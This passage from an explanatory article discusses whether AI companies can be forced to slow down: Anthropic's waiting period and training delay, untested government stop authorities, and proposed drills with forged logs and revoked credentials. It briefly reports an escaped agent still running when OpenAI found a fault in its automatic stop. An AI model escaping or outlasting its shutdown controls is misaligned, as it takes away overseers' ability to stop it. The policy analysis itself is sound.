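Companies have adopted some of these measures voluntarily. Anthropic is introducing a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which gave its staff time to fix over 18,000 security issues. These measures suggest that a company can choose to slow down, but because an executive could cancel either one, they are weaker evidence that anyone could force it to.

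There is no public record of a company or government running an exercise to test these proposals against a plotting chief executive. The Commerce Department got two models withdrawn in June, but it used export controls and Anthropic cooperated. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and want independent observers present when it is tested.

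A useful exercise need not be expensive. Organisers could give directors, a state attorney general and a cloud company two sets of logs, one of them forged, and 48 hours to decide what to do. Technicians could cancel the chief executive's credentials for an afternoon while a security team tried to regain access on his behalf. A drill might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before September, when the company discovered it while an escaped agent was still running.
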